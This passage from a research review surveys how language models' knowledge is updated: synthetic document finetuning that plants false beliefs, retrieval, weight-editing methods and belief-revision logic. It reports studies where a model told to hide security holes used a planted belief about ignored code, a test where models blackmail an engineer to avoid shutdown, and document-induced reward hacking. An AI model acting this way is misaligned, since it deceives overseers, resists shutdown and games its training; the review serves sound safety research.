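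The other precaution is to mix the synthetic text with an equal number of tokens of ordinary web text. Half of the training then trains the model to continue ordinary text as it did before. Slocum and colleagues also found that, without web text, a model could more easily recognise the implanted fact as false.

### Which claims took hold

Wang and colleagues tried to insert twelve false claims, four in each of three classes. The table gives some of them.

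| Class | Inserted claim | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | A Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan in December 2024 | It crashed, killing 179 people |
| | Donald Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway | He announced the $500 billion Stargate project |
| Event before the cutoff | A judge upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package | She struck it down |
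| | Saudi Arabia was one of twelve bidders for the 2034 World Cup | It was the only bidder |
| Egregiously false | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | It weakens with the square |
| | The results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is | They are the same everywhere |

Four tests measured belief in the inserted claim, so a high score means that the model went along with the falsehood:

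- MCQ Knowledge asks a multiple-choice question about the claim, with four options.
- MCQ Distinguish offers the true version and the false one among the options.
- Open-Ended Belief asks for a free answer, and a second model judges which version it fits.
- Generative Distinguish shows the model descriptions of both versions and has it reason about which is more likely to be true.

In every class, training raised MCQ Knowledge scores, and the models chose the false version over the true one and answered open-ended questions accordingly. Scores on Generative Distinguish, the strictest test, fell with each less plausible class of claims. Wang and colleagues conclude that SDF inserts all but the most implausible claims.

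The results for recent events are harder to interpret for two reasons. The true events after the cutoff were surprising, so even the untrained model often picked the false version. The models also refused to answer many open-ended questions about news because they treated the events as later than their cutoff. The untrained model refused about half of these questions and the trained model about a fifth, and the scores cover only the questions they answered.

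*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* repeated the experiment with a false claim about honey spoiling, training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents for three epochs. The model scored between 48 and 78 per cent on the four tests. The paper roughly estimates that Wang and colleagues' scores for egregiously false claims ranged from 45 to 80 per cent with a similar amount of training. But a model that hadn't been trained on the documents scored 100 per cent on all four tests when told to pretend to believe the claim. The tests can therefore show that a model acts as if a claim were true, but they can't rule out that it is pretending.

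An inserted belief can affect a model's answers on some tasks and not others, as the claim about gravity shows. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, doubling the distance would leave an eighth of the force instead of a quarter. After training on documents that presented this cubic law as true, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of both the cubic law and the inverse-square law and asked which was true, it chose the inverse-square law.

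A model can even act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always ignore code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security holes in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, which could have revealed what it was doing, although its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was near zero. Stating the claim in the model's instructions also worked, so this trap did not require SDF.

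Other checks suggest that the models did more than recite the plausible claims. Telling them that they had just trained on something false, and asking them to reason from first principles, lowered Generative Distinguish only slightly. Further training on mathematics did not weaken the beliefs. Wang and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that classifies statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. They built it by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe was right 95 per cent of the time on simple statements about cities and numbers. In the trained models, it rated the inserted claims as truer overall than the facts they had replaced.

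### What makes the documents effective

Documents need to agree with one another and with the claim. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step sharply increased belief, and that for some claims training succeeded only with it. In June 2025 they traced much of this effect to a bug. The model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had helped largely by repairing these inconsistencies. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

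Realism seems to matter less. The revised documents were more consistent than the first drafts, but the models that rated them scored them as looking more machine-written. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context, which lacked the variety of blogs and handouts. It did about as well on Generative Distinguish as a model trained on a million tokens of revised documents. This weakens the argument that instilling a belief requires many kinds of text, at least for this test.

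Every model that Wang and colleagues tried believed the claims more strongly after training on more documents, across runs of 10,000 to 80,000. Repeated passes through the same documents also helped Llama. Højmark and Scheurer, of Apollo Research, got good results with about 9,600 documents. Their documents were longer, at about 2,100 tokens each instead of roughly 500, so their total of 20.5 million tokens was close to that of Slocum and colleagues. Keeping the total fixed, they compared one pass through many documents with several passes through fewer. In several experiments, three passes through a third as many documents worked best.

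Without intervention, a document generator produces much less variety than the number of documents suggests. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They began listing names and phrases for the generator to avoid and putting random names into its prompts.

Højmark and Scheurer's main difficulty was that models answered direct questions about an inserted fact correctly but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. They therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text as well, to make the fact come up more readily. Writing documents closer to the task also helped. A general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, while documents about what European rules require in TypeScript services can. If a belief has to be taught separately for each setting,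 it is less connected across settings than the case for SDF assumes. Højmark and Scheurer think this may be mostly a weakness of smaller models.

Wang and colleagues collected real news articles about events after the training cutoff and matched them to synthetic documents by token count. Training on either set taught the events about equally well. An operator updating a model about a new president could therefore train it on news coverage, although synthetic documents are easier to produce in bulk and to keep consistent.

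Evidence is mixed on whether models discount unreliable sources. *Alignment Pretraining Could Backfire* cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who showed that models can learn to judge a document's quality without instruction, and that this changes how they take in its contents. But *Negation Neglect* (2026) describes models that fail to learn negations from documents labelling a claim as false. One reader of that work concluded that SDF works for somewhat surprising reasons and is less likely to keep working in future models. If a model absorbs a claim despite a plain warning, we can infer little about how well it weighs evidence from the fact that it accepts the claim in an SDF document.

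### What the training costs

Each new set of facts needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents, to implant 25 facts separately. They want to replace such runs with a single model that accepts facts placed in its prompt. Someone updating a model's knowledge of who holds office can include many facts in one run, but will need another run after the next election.

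Training on documents can also undo part of a chat model's earlier training. Højmark and Scheurer found that some models sometimes failed to stop at the end of an answer and continued with random tokens or text resembling web pages. This affected between 2 and 10 per cent of answers from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, and almost none from Kimi K2.5. In reply to a reader's question about general ability, they also reported lower scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Another team told them that it avoids such losses by training on the documents before the chat training.

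Wang and colleagues found that training on documents had little effect on the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini lost much more of its general ability, probably because OpenAI's finetuning service accepts only conversations, so they had to present each document as an assistant's reply.

Ordinary tests of ability can miss a different kind of damage. Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Grafting*, devised a test of whether a model can tell real things from made-up ones. The model reads "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and the tester records the probability *p* that it continues with "real" rather than "fictional". Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to 24 real entities, the set *R*, and 24 fictional ones, the set *F*:

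$$\text{separation} = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{e \in R} p(e) - \frac{1}{24}\sum_{e \in F} p(e)$$

A score of 1 means that the model tells real and fictional entities apart perfectly, and 0 means that it can't tell them apart at all. Some of the fictional entities were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River. Sutradhar and Roger report that versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, lost this ability after SDF on a single fact, yet their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within noise of the original model's. A model can therefore pass the usual tests even though it has become more likely to treat invented things as real. Of the four usual scores, this is a failure of locality, on questions that the standard test sets don't include.

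### Documents in alignment training

Anthropic also uses synthetic documents to shape how its models behave. This builds on a preliminary result from Hu, Wright and colleagues in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make the model do it more or less often.

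Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic applies this to its constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Claude writes blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, as well as stories in which an AI follows it. The prompts forbid inventing facts about the constitution or the world and using the names "Sarah" and "Chen". After pretraining, a model is trained on these texts, then on ordinary conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

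One test puts the model in a fictional company where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote the documents as conversations and found that the conversations taught the constitution's contents less well. Anthropic has used these training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, together with examples of careful ethical advice and more varied reinforcement learning, so the good behaviour of those models cannot be attributed to the documents alone.

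Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. They had learned about a character from the documents but did not fully identify with it.

Other developers are testing similar methods. OpenAI's *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* reports preliminary experiments that train larger models on fictional scenarios about AI systems that choose well or badly. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on conversations, and reports that the conversations were effective at instilling the traits, even in unfamiliar situations.

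### Whether a capable model would notice

*Alignment Pretraining Could Backfire* objects that language models are good at inferring where a text comes from. A synthetic article describes events that no other text mentions, so a capable model should be able to recognise it as fabricated and learn from it differently. The model might also conclude that its developers are trying to control what it knows, and behave accordingly.

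A reply in the discussion of that essay argues that this would require one of two things. Either the model already understands its own situation while it trains on the documents, which the reply describes as unlikely even for much more capable models, or it later recalls the documents in enough detail to reason about them. This argument suggests that documents are safer early in training than late. It offers less reassurance about SDF on a finished chat model, which may already know a good deal about how developers train it.

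Wang and colleagues found that belief did not decline across three increasingly capable Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that more advanced models may recover the truth through introspection or knowledge of the technique. Anthropic's later use of synthetic documents about its constitution gives only limited reassurance, because the constitution is real and a model that recognises a document as synthetic can still check it against the constitution.

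False documents may also make models less willing to trust true statements from their developers. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues advise caution in using SDF outside research. They recommend that developers who use it on a widely deployed model tell the model that it has had such training, even if they don't say which facts are false. Correct updates avoid deception, since a document announcing the new president can be both genuine and accurate.

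## The view that changing facts belong outside the weights

An operator can show a model an accurate article about the new president when someone asks who the president is, instead of training the model on the article. People who favour this approach leave the weights unchanged and store facts that change as text, which anyone can read, date, correct or delete. The model still needs its weights to understand the question and the article, but it no longer has to recall who holds the office.

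If the operator removes the article, the model answers "Biden" again. So by the behavioural definition, the up-to-date belief belongs to the model and the article together, while the weights alone still hold the old one. Supporters can accept this, since users normally deal with the whole system.

### Ways of supplying the fact

The simplest method is to write the fact into the prompt. If the text before the question states that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, attention can copy the name into the answer. This works for a few facts, but an operator who can't predict the questions would have to include everything that has changed since the training cutoff. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, tried this by giving Mixtral-8x7B, which can read about 32,000 tokens at once, a growing series of dated news articles. As the articles accumulated,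 the model did worse than systems that picked out a few relevant passages. Reading everything worked better with conversations of about 11,000 tokens, which fitted into the prompt whole. The model answered 71.6 per cent of questions about facts that had changed once, against 56.7 per cent when it saw only selected passages.

Selecting the passages is called retrieval, and the full procedure is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model, separate from the one that answers, turns every stored passage *d* into a vector *E(d)* in advance. When a question *q* arrives, it turns that into a vector too, and the system computes

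$$\text{score}(q, d) = E(q)^{T} E(d)$$

for each passage. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions, which the embedding model has learned to arrange for texts on the same subject. The system puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt. For "Who is president of the United States?", these might include a report of the 2025 inauguration, from which the model can read off "Trump". To update the system, the operator adds a passage to the store.

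Three well-known editors also leave the original weights unchanged but build a separate memory for the edits:

- SERAC (2022) stores the edits as text. A small classifier checks whether an incoming question falls within the scope of a stored edit. The presidency question does, so a second, smaller model answers it using the edit. The original model answers everything else.
- GRACE (2023) stores pairs of vectors at one layer. If the hidden state for the presidency question is close enough to a stored one, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the paired vector, which leads the model to say "Trump". Otherwise the layer works as before.
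- WISE (2024) trains a copy of part of a layer on the edits. A routing rule sends the presidency question through the copy and unrelated questions through the original.

All three depend on recognising which questions an edit covers. If the classifier, the distance check or the routing rule misses a paraphrase, the original model answers it with the old fact.

### Why a small change can be a large disturbance

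The main argument for keeping facts outside the weights is the damage that repeated weight edits do. Ren and colleagues explain this damage geometrically. They consider a feed-forward layer with output *h* = φ(*Wx*) and an edit that changes *W* to *W* + Δ*W*. Suppose that *n* ordinary inputs go through the unedited layer. After subtracting the average output, a singular value decomposition finds the directions *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on along which the outputs vary, with a singular value σ<sub>k</sub> for each that measures how much they vary. The typical size of an output along direction *u<sub>k</sub>* is

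$$\text{RMS}(h_k) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_k^{T} h^{(i)}\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The edit changes the output by some vector Δ*h*, and the part of this change along *u<sub>k</sub>* is *c<sub>k</sub>* = *u<sub>k</sub>*<sup>T</sup>Δ*h*. Dividing its size by the typical size gives the relative change:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

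When *R<sub>k</sub>* is above 1, the edit has moved the output along that direction by more than its usual size.

With 100 inputs and two directions whose singular values are 50 and 0.1, outputs typically measure 5 along the strong direction and 0.01 along the weak one. An edit that moves the output by 0.05 along both causes a relative change of 0.01 in the strong direction, which hardly matters, and 5 in the weak one. Real models have far greater contrasts. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes in that layer were in weak directions, and a single edit often pushed *R<sub>k</sub>* above 1 in many directions.

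Repeated edits can add up. If each of *T* edits pushes the output the same way along a weak direction, then

$$R_k^{(T)} \approx T \cdot R_k^{(1)}$$

This is the worst case, since real edits can partly cancel each other out. But Ren and colleagues also found that the weak directions shift as edits accumulate, which could make the outcome worse than the formula predicts.

The central theorem follows almost directly from the definition of *R<sub>k</sub>*, because any fixed change is large compared with something small enough. The theorem doesn't show that the weak directions carry anything the model needs, or that edits put much of their change there, and Ren and colleagues say they assume neither. They assume that the layer's outputs have very weak directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the main directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits.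 Their measurements suggest that the third assumption soon fails.

Their evidence for the first assumption, which they call "dimensional collapse", is also less uniform than that term suggests. In layers 5 to 25 of the Llama model, the effective number of directions in use was still 76 to 80 per cent of the available 4,096. It fell to half in layer 30 and a quarter in layer 31, but locate-and-edit methods usually change much earlier layers.

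To connect the geometry with behaviour, Ren and colleagues correlated the relative changes with the four usual scores over a sequence of edits. Larger changes went with lower reliability for MEMIT (a correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation on any of the four scores. The changes and the scores can both worsen just because there are more edits, so these correlations can't show that distortion in weak directions causes the failures. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory.

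### Weight edits against a store of text

Their experimental comparison doesn't depend on that theory. It covers four models with seven or eight billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with further checks on Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. Each edited model wrote an answer, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether it had the right meaning. This test is harder to pass than one that only checks whether the new object is more probable than the old one.

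The retrieval baseline, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), keeps new facts as text and selects relevant ones for the prompt. Three of the five researchers behind the comparison had earlier developed SCR, so they were testing their own method against others. The table shows percentage scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, after a sequence of zsRE edits.

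| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The locality column apparently counts correct answers to unrelated questions. Under the usual definition, which measures how often answers match the unedited model's, the unedited model would score 100 per cent, not 15.5. SCR did not change the score.

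GRACE and WISE did poorly even though neither changes the original weights. GRACE gave the new answer to 38 per cent of the edited questions but did no better than the unedited model on paraphrases, as one would expect if its distance check recognises little beyond the original wording. These results give much more support to keeping facts as text the model can read than to external memories in general.

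On the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit did better, scoring 69.5 per cent on reliability and 55.5 per cent on generalisation, but it scored below 9 per cent on both locality and portability. In the reasoning model, an edit could produce the right next word and still fail because the model then returned to the outdated fact in its written reasoning. Some models invented explanations to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

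Weight editors differed widely in how much they damaged mathematical reasoning. After ten edits, accuracy had dropped by an average of 2.7 points with ROME and to zero with MEND. After 100 edits, it was also close to zero with ROME but almost unchanged with AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues' summary that weight editing consistently damages core abilities is therefore too broad for this test, although AlphaEdit did lose on locality. They didn't test SDF.

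Retrieval adds computation to every question, because the system has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt. A weight edit takes longer to make but adds no computation to later questions. Someone with a few stable corrections and millions of questions could reasonably prefer the edit. For facts that change often, being able to update the store quickly matters more.

### Can an edited model still judge a document?

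An operator might edit some facts into the weights and retrieve the rest. This assumes that an edited model handles retrieved text as well as it did before editing. *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad* (Anand, 2026) tested that assumption on unedited facts. The work is a single-author preprint from September 2026, so its results need independent confirmation.

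Anand measured how strongly a model prefers a document's answer to its own. For a question *q* and a supplied passage *c*, let *y*<sub>mem</sub> be the answer that the unedited model remembers and *y*<sub>alt</sub> a competing answer. The measure is

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

If the model's stored answer is Biden and a passage names Trump, a positive *M* means that the model favours the passage. Some passages agreed with the stored answer. The others gave the competing answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A model that judges well should accept some of these and reject others, so *M* should vary a good deal between facts.

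The main experiment made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured *M* on 174 unrelated facts. The table compares one editor, a cautiously tuned LoRA, with locate-and-edit methods and with random weight changes of matching size. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread is the standard deviation of *M* on plain false claims, relative to the unedited model. The last column is explained below.

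| After 1,000 edits | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random changes | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The cautious LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places but reduced the spread by 36 per cent. A smaller spread would be harmless if the model still ranked its decisions correctly. To check this, Anand measured the error rate on the questions where the model's preference was clearest, added less clear ones step by step, and took the area under the resulting curve. The last column shows how much that area grew. Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. LoRA also shifted the model's preference towards its memory, while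 MEMIT shifted it somewhat towards the passage.

The LoRA result is weaker evidence than the unchanged MMLU score suggests, because perplexity nearly tripled. When Anand damaged the model with random changes until perplexity reached 25.97, selective error rose by 0.088, about four fifths of the rise with LoRA. That damage also cut MMLU to 37.25 per cent, so the two cases aren't equivalent, but much of the LoRA effect could come from a general loss of fluency. MEMIT provides stronger evidence because it raised selective error almost as much as LoRA did while increasing perplexity only slightly. The size of the effect also varies between models, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct the rise with LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the same edits.

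Anand then tested the edited models with actual retrieval, using a store that held a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for every question. The unedited Qwen model answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1 per cent after the LoRA edits and 45.4 per cent after MEMIT. This was a stress test because the system retrieved all three documents for every question, and the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

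Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral, and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal, because these scores compare the probabilities of given answers, and a model can still rank two names correctly after losing most of its other abilities. Anand used the published settings except for a smaller text sample to estimate the covariance of keys, which may have affected MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

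### The editors' reply

Developers of weight editors agree that older methods break down but argue that better ones don't have to. Three methods from 2026 survive thousands of edits made one at a time, according to their developers.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame the practice of adding one change after another to a matrix, which inflates its overall size and makes it numerically unstable. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix *Q* instead, which amounts to a rotation or reflection of its outputs. With the symbols used earlier for MEMIT, it solves

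$$\min_{Q^{T}Q = I}\; \lambda \left\|QWK_0 - WK_0\right\|^2 + \left\|QWK_1 - M_1\right\|^2$$

The first term keeps old outputs in place, and the second moves the edited ones towards their targets. Multiplying *W* by *Q* can't change its norm or its condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value.

In the earlier toy example, a quarter turn takes the output for the United States from (2, 0) to (0, 2). It can't reach the target of (0, 3), because rotations preserve length. It also moves France's output from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to turn one output without disturbing others, but a stable matrix doesn't guarantee unchanged answers. Xu and colleagues report that after 4,000 CounterFact edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, MOSE scored 98.9 per cent for reliability and 89.7 per cent for locality.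 They also report that the model kept 95.7 per cent of its general abilities, measured on four language tasks.

*HiEdit*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), builds on methods that train a network to make edits, such as MEND. One network chooses which layers to change for each fact, and another produces the changes. After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 82.1 per cent of the edited questions, and its performance on general language tasks held up in runs of up to 20,000 edits. Choosing the layers at random gave almost the same success rate, 80 to 81 per cent, but did more harm to unrelated answers. On CounterFact, the success rate was 66.5 per cent under the usual test, in which the new answer must be more probable than the old one, and 31.7 per cent when the new answer had to be the model's most probable one.

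*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) tries to fix a fault in AlphaEdit, whose approximate projection lets through small changes to old facts that add up over many edits. In the paper's measurements, the total often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit adds back a penalty for disturbing old facts and also protects the facts it has already edited. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, it produced the new answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, while the rival methods scored zero. But correct answers to unrelated questions fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent, and on Qwen3-4B from 14.0 to 3.8. On zsRE, the method reached 96.6 per cent on edited questions with no loss on unrelated ones.

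These figures show that models don't always collapse after a few hundred edits. They are harder to compare across studies, because the same baseline scores so differently in each. AlphaEdit still had a reliability of 90.2 per cent after 4,000 CounterFact edits in the MOSE experiments, but had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits in the BetaEdit experiments. Both used eight-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. All three studies compare their methods only with other ways of changing weights, and none repeats Anand's test of how edited models treat documents.

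BetaEdit also struggles when several edits share a subject, as Liu and colleagues warn. CounterFact and zsRE normally give each edit a different subject, so the edits have fairly distinct keys. But an operator tracking the American president, vice-president and other office-holders would make many edits with "United States" as the subject. A later change of president would have to alter the output for a key that BetaEdit has begun to protect.

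Liu and colleagues argue for this limit but test it only indirectly. They attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", so that many edits shared nearly the same key. On LLaMA3, edit success was 54.7 per cent after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. When edits were attached to the subject instead, success was 95.6 per cent after 2,000. Edits that share a subject may interfere less, since only some of them would collide.

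### Outdated documents and ignored ones

A store of text avoids this interference, but it can contain contradictions. Adding a report of Trump's inauguration doesn't remove older articles that call Biden the president, and retrieval may return either. Li and colleagues give the example of an article announcing that Charles has succeeded Elizabeth II. An older entry may still list Elizabeth as Scotland's head of state, and someone who asks about Scotland may get that entry.

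The ERASE system revises its store of facts whenever a new document arrives. It retrieves existing facts that resemble the document and has a language model decide whether the document supports each one, makes it false or doesn't affect it. The model then tries to rewrite the false ones and adds new facts from the document. ERASE also records when each fact was known to be true or false. Given a report of his successor's inauguration, ERASE should mark "Joe Biden is president of the United States" as no longer true or replace the name.

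Li and colleagues tested ERASE on news from November 2021 to April 2024 and on invented conversations. They report gains over ordinary retrieval of 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and 6 to 10 with Llama-3-8B. In the conversations, ERASE raised Mixtral's accuracy from 50.9 to 57.9 per cent on facts that changed at least twice, but lowered it from 86.0 to 82.0 per cent on facts that never changed, probably because breaking conversations into separate facts loses some detail. ERASE brought little or no benefit when the model had to infer a change, for example that Jane is no longer Bob's colleague because Bob has a new job. Both systems also became worse at recalling answers that had been correct at the start.

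Revision also takes computation. Processing one new conversation segment used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 1,700 for a typical question. The approach is worthwhile only if people ask far more questions than there are new documents, which Li and colleagues expect in most uses.

The quality of the store matters when interpreting Ren and colleagues' results. SCR scored 90 per cent with a store built from the new facts, without outdated articles. Anand's unedited model scored 59.2 per cent when retrieval returned conflicting documents for every question. The models and questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much a bad store lowers scores, but SCR's result depends on someone having already cleaned up the store.

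A model may not use the right document even when it is in the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models do worse when their answers must contradict what they learned in training, except on tasks that need no knowledge. The less plausible the supplied text, the more they rely on memory. A model could therefore fall back on memory when a document reports a surprising but true change of office-holder.

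Researchers disagree about whether facts that change over time are especially hard to override with supplied text. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two studies that had reached opposite conclusions. DYNAMICQA measured how far supplied text shifts the probabilities of a model's answers, and found time-dependent facts more resistant. MULAN counted how often the text actually changed a memorised answer. The two measures can disagree because a document can make an answer such as "Trump" much more likely without making it the model's first choice.

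*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) examines what models write while they deal with such conflicts. Its test uses facts from Wikidata, a public database, including both stable facts and facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. The models often mentioned on their own that a changed fact might have changed, and almost never did so for stable facts, but this rarely affected their final answers. Smaller models seldom detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but still failed to act on it. Asking the models to consider whether a fact could have changed made them discuss it more but didn't make their answers more accurate.

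## The view that an update should not erase the past

A false belief about Barack Obama's birthplace is not worth keeping, but an outdated belief that Joe Biden is president still gives the right answer to a question about 2023. Supporters of the fourth view therefore think editing methods should handle corrections and updates differently. Logicians thinking about databases and robots reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s.

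### Revising a set of beliefs

The standard account of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, together with everything that follows from them. Nobody really believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but the assumption keeps the logic simple. Three operations change the set:

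- Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever stands in contradiction to it.

In knowledge editing, teaching a model about a new subject resembles expansion, erasing a private address resembles contraction, and correcting a birthplace resembles revision.

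Revision combines the other two. To revise *K* by a sentence *p*, one first removes its negation and then adds *p*:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Suppose someone believes that Obama was born in Kenya, that Hawaii is not in Kenya, and that nobody is born in two places. These beliefs imply that he was not born in Hawaii, so to accept that he was, the person has to give up at least one of them. AGM requires giving up as little as possible, and Gärdenfors later proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first. The rule about birthplaces explains a lot, so the person keeps it and gives up the belief that Obama was born in Kenya.

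When the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, AGM requires the person to add it, draw the consequences and keep everything else. This assumes that the new sentence describes the same state of affairs as the old ones. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, trace the assumption to AGM's origins in the philosophy of science, where it is reasonable because the laws of physics don't change during an experiment.

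### The book and the magazine

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in 1991 that this rule fails when the world changes. The book version of their paper, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), uses "revision" for new information about a static world and "update" for bringing beliefs into line with a changed one. Most changes to ordinary databases, such as giving an employee a 5 per cent raise, are updates in this sense.

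Their best-known example concerns a room with a book and a magazine, exactly one of which is on the floor. With *b* for "the book is on the floor" and *m* for "the magazine is on the floor", the starting belief is

$$\psi = (b \wedge \neg m) \vee (\neg b \wedge m)$$

Someone looks in and reports that the book is on the floor, so the magazine is not. Now suppose instead that nobody looks in, and a robot enters, having been told to put the book on the floor. Afterwards the book is certainly there, but the magazine may be there too, because the robot wasn't told to pick it up.

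| Possible situation at the start | After the report | After the robot's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the floor | Only the book is on the floor | Only the book is on the floor |
| Only the magazine is on the floor | Ruled out | Both are on the floor |

In both cases the new sentence is *b*, which is consistent with ψ, so AGM gives the same result, *b* ∧ ¬*m*. This would be a mistake after the robot's visit, because putting a book down doesn't make a magazine disappear, and nothing has shown that the magazine wasn't there already.

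Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules avoid the mistake by changing each possible situation separately. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, write the relevant rule as

$$(\psi_1 \vee \psi_2) \diamond \mu \;\leftrightarrow\; (\psi_1 \diamond \mu) \vee (\psi_2 \diamond \mu)$$

where ⋄ stands for an update and μ for the new sentence. If only the book was on the floor, *b* is already true and nothing needs to change. If only the magazine was, the smallest change that makes *b* true adds the book and leaves the magazine alone. Putting the two results together gives

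$$\psi \diamond b \;\leftrightarrow\; (b \wedge \neg m) \vee (b \wedge m) \;\leftrightarrow\; b$$

so nothing follows about the magazine. A report can rule out one of the starting situations, because it is evidence about which of them was real. The robot's action is no such evidence, since it could have found either.

Logicians still disagree about the details. Delgrande and colleagues report that Herzig and Rifi would keep only four of Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight rules, including the one above. Aravanis (2021) makes the same basic distinction as Katsuno and Mendelzon, between a change in the world and a change in how someone describes it.

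### Giving each belief a date

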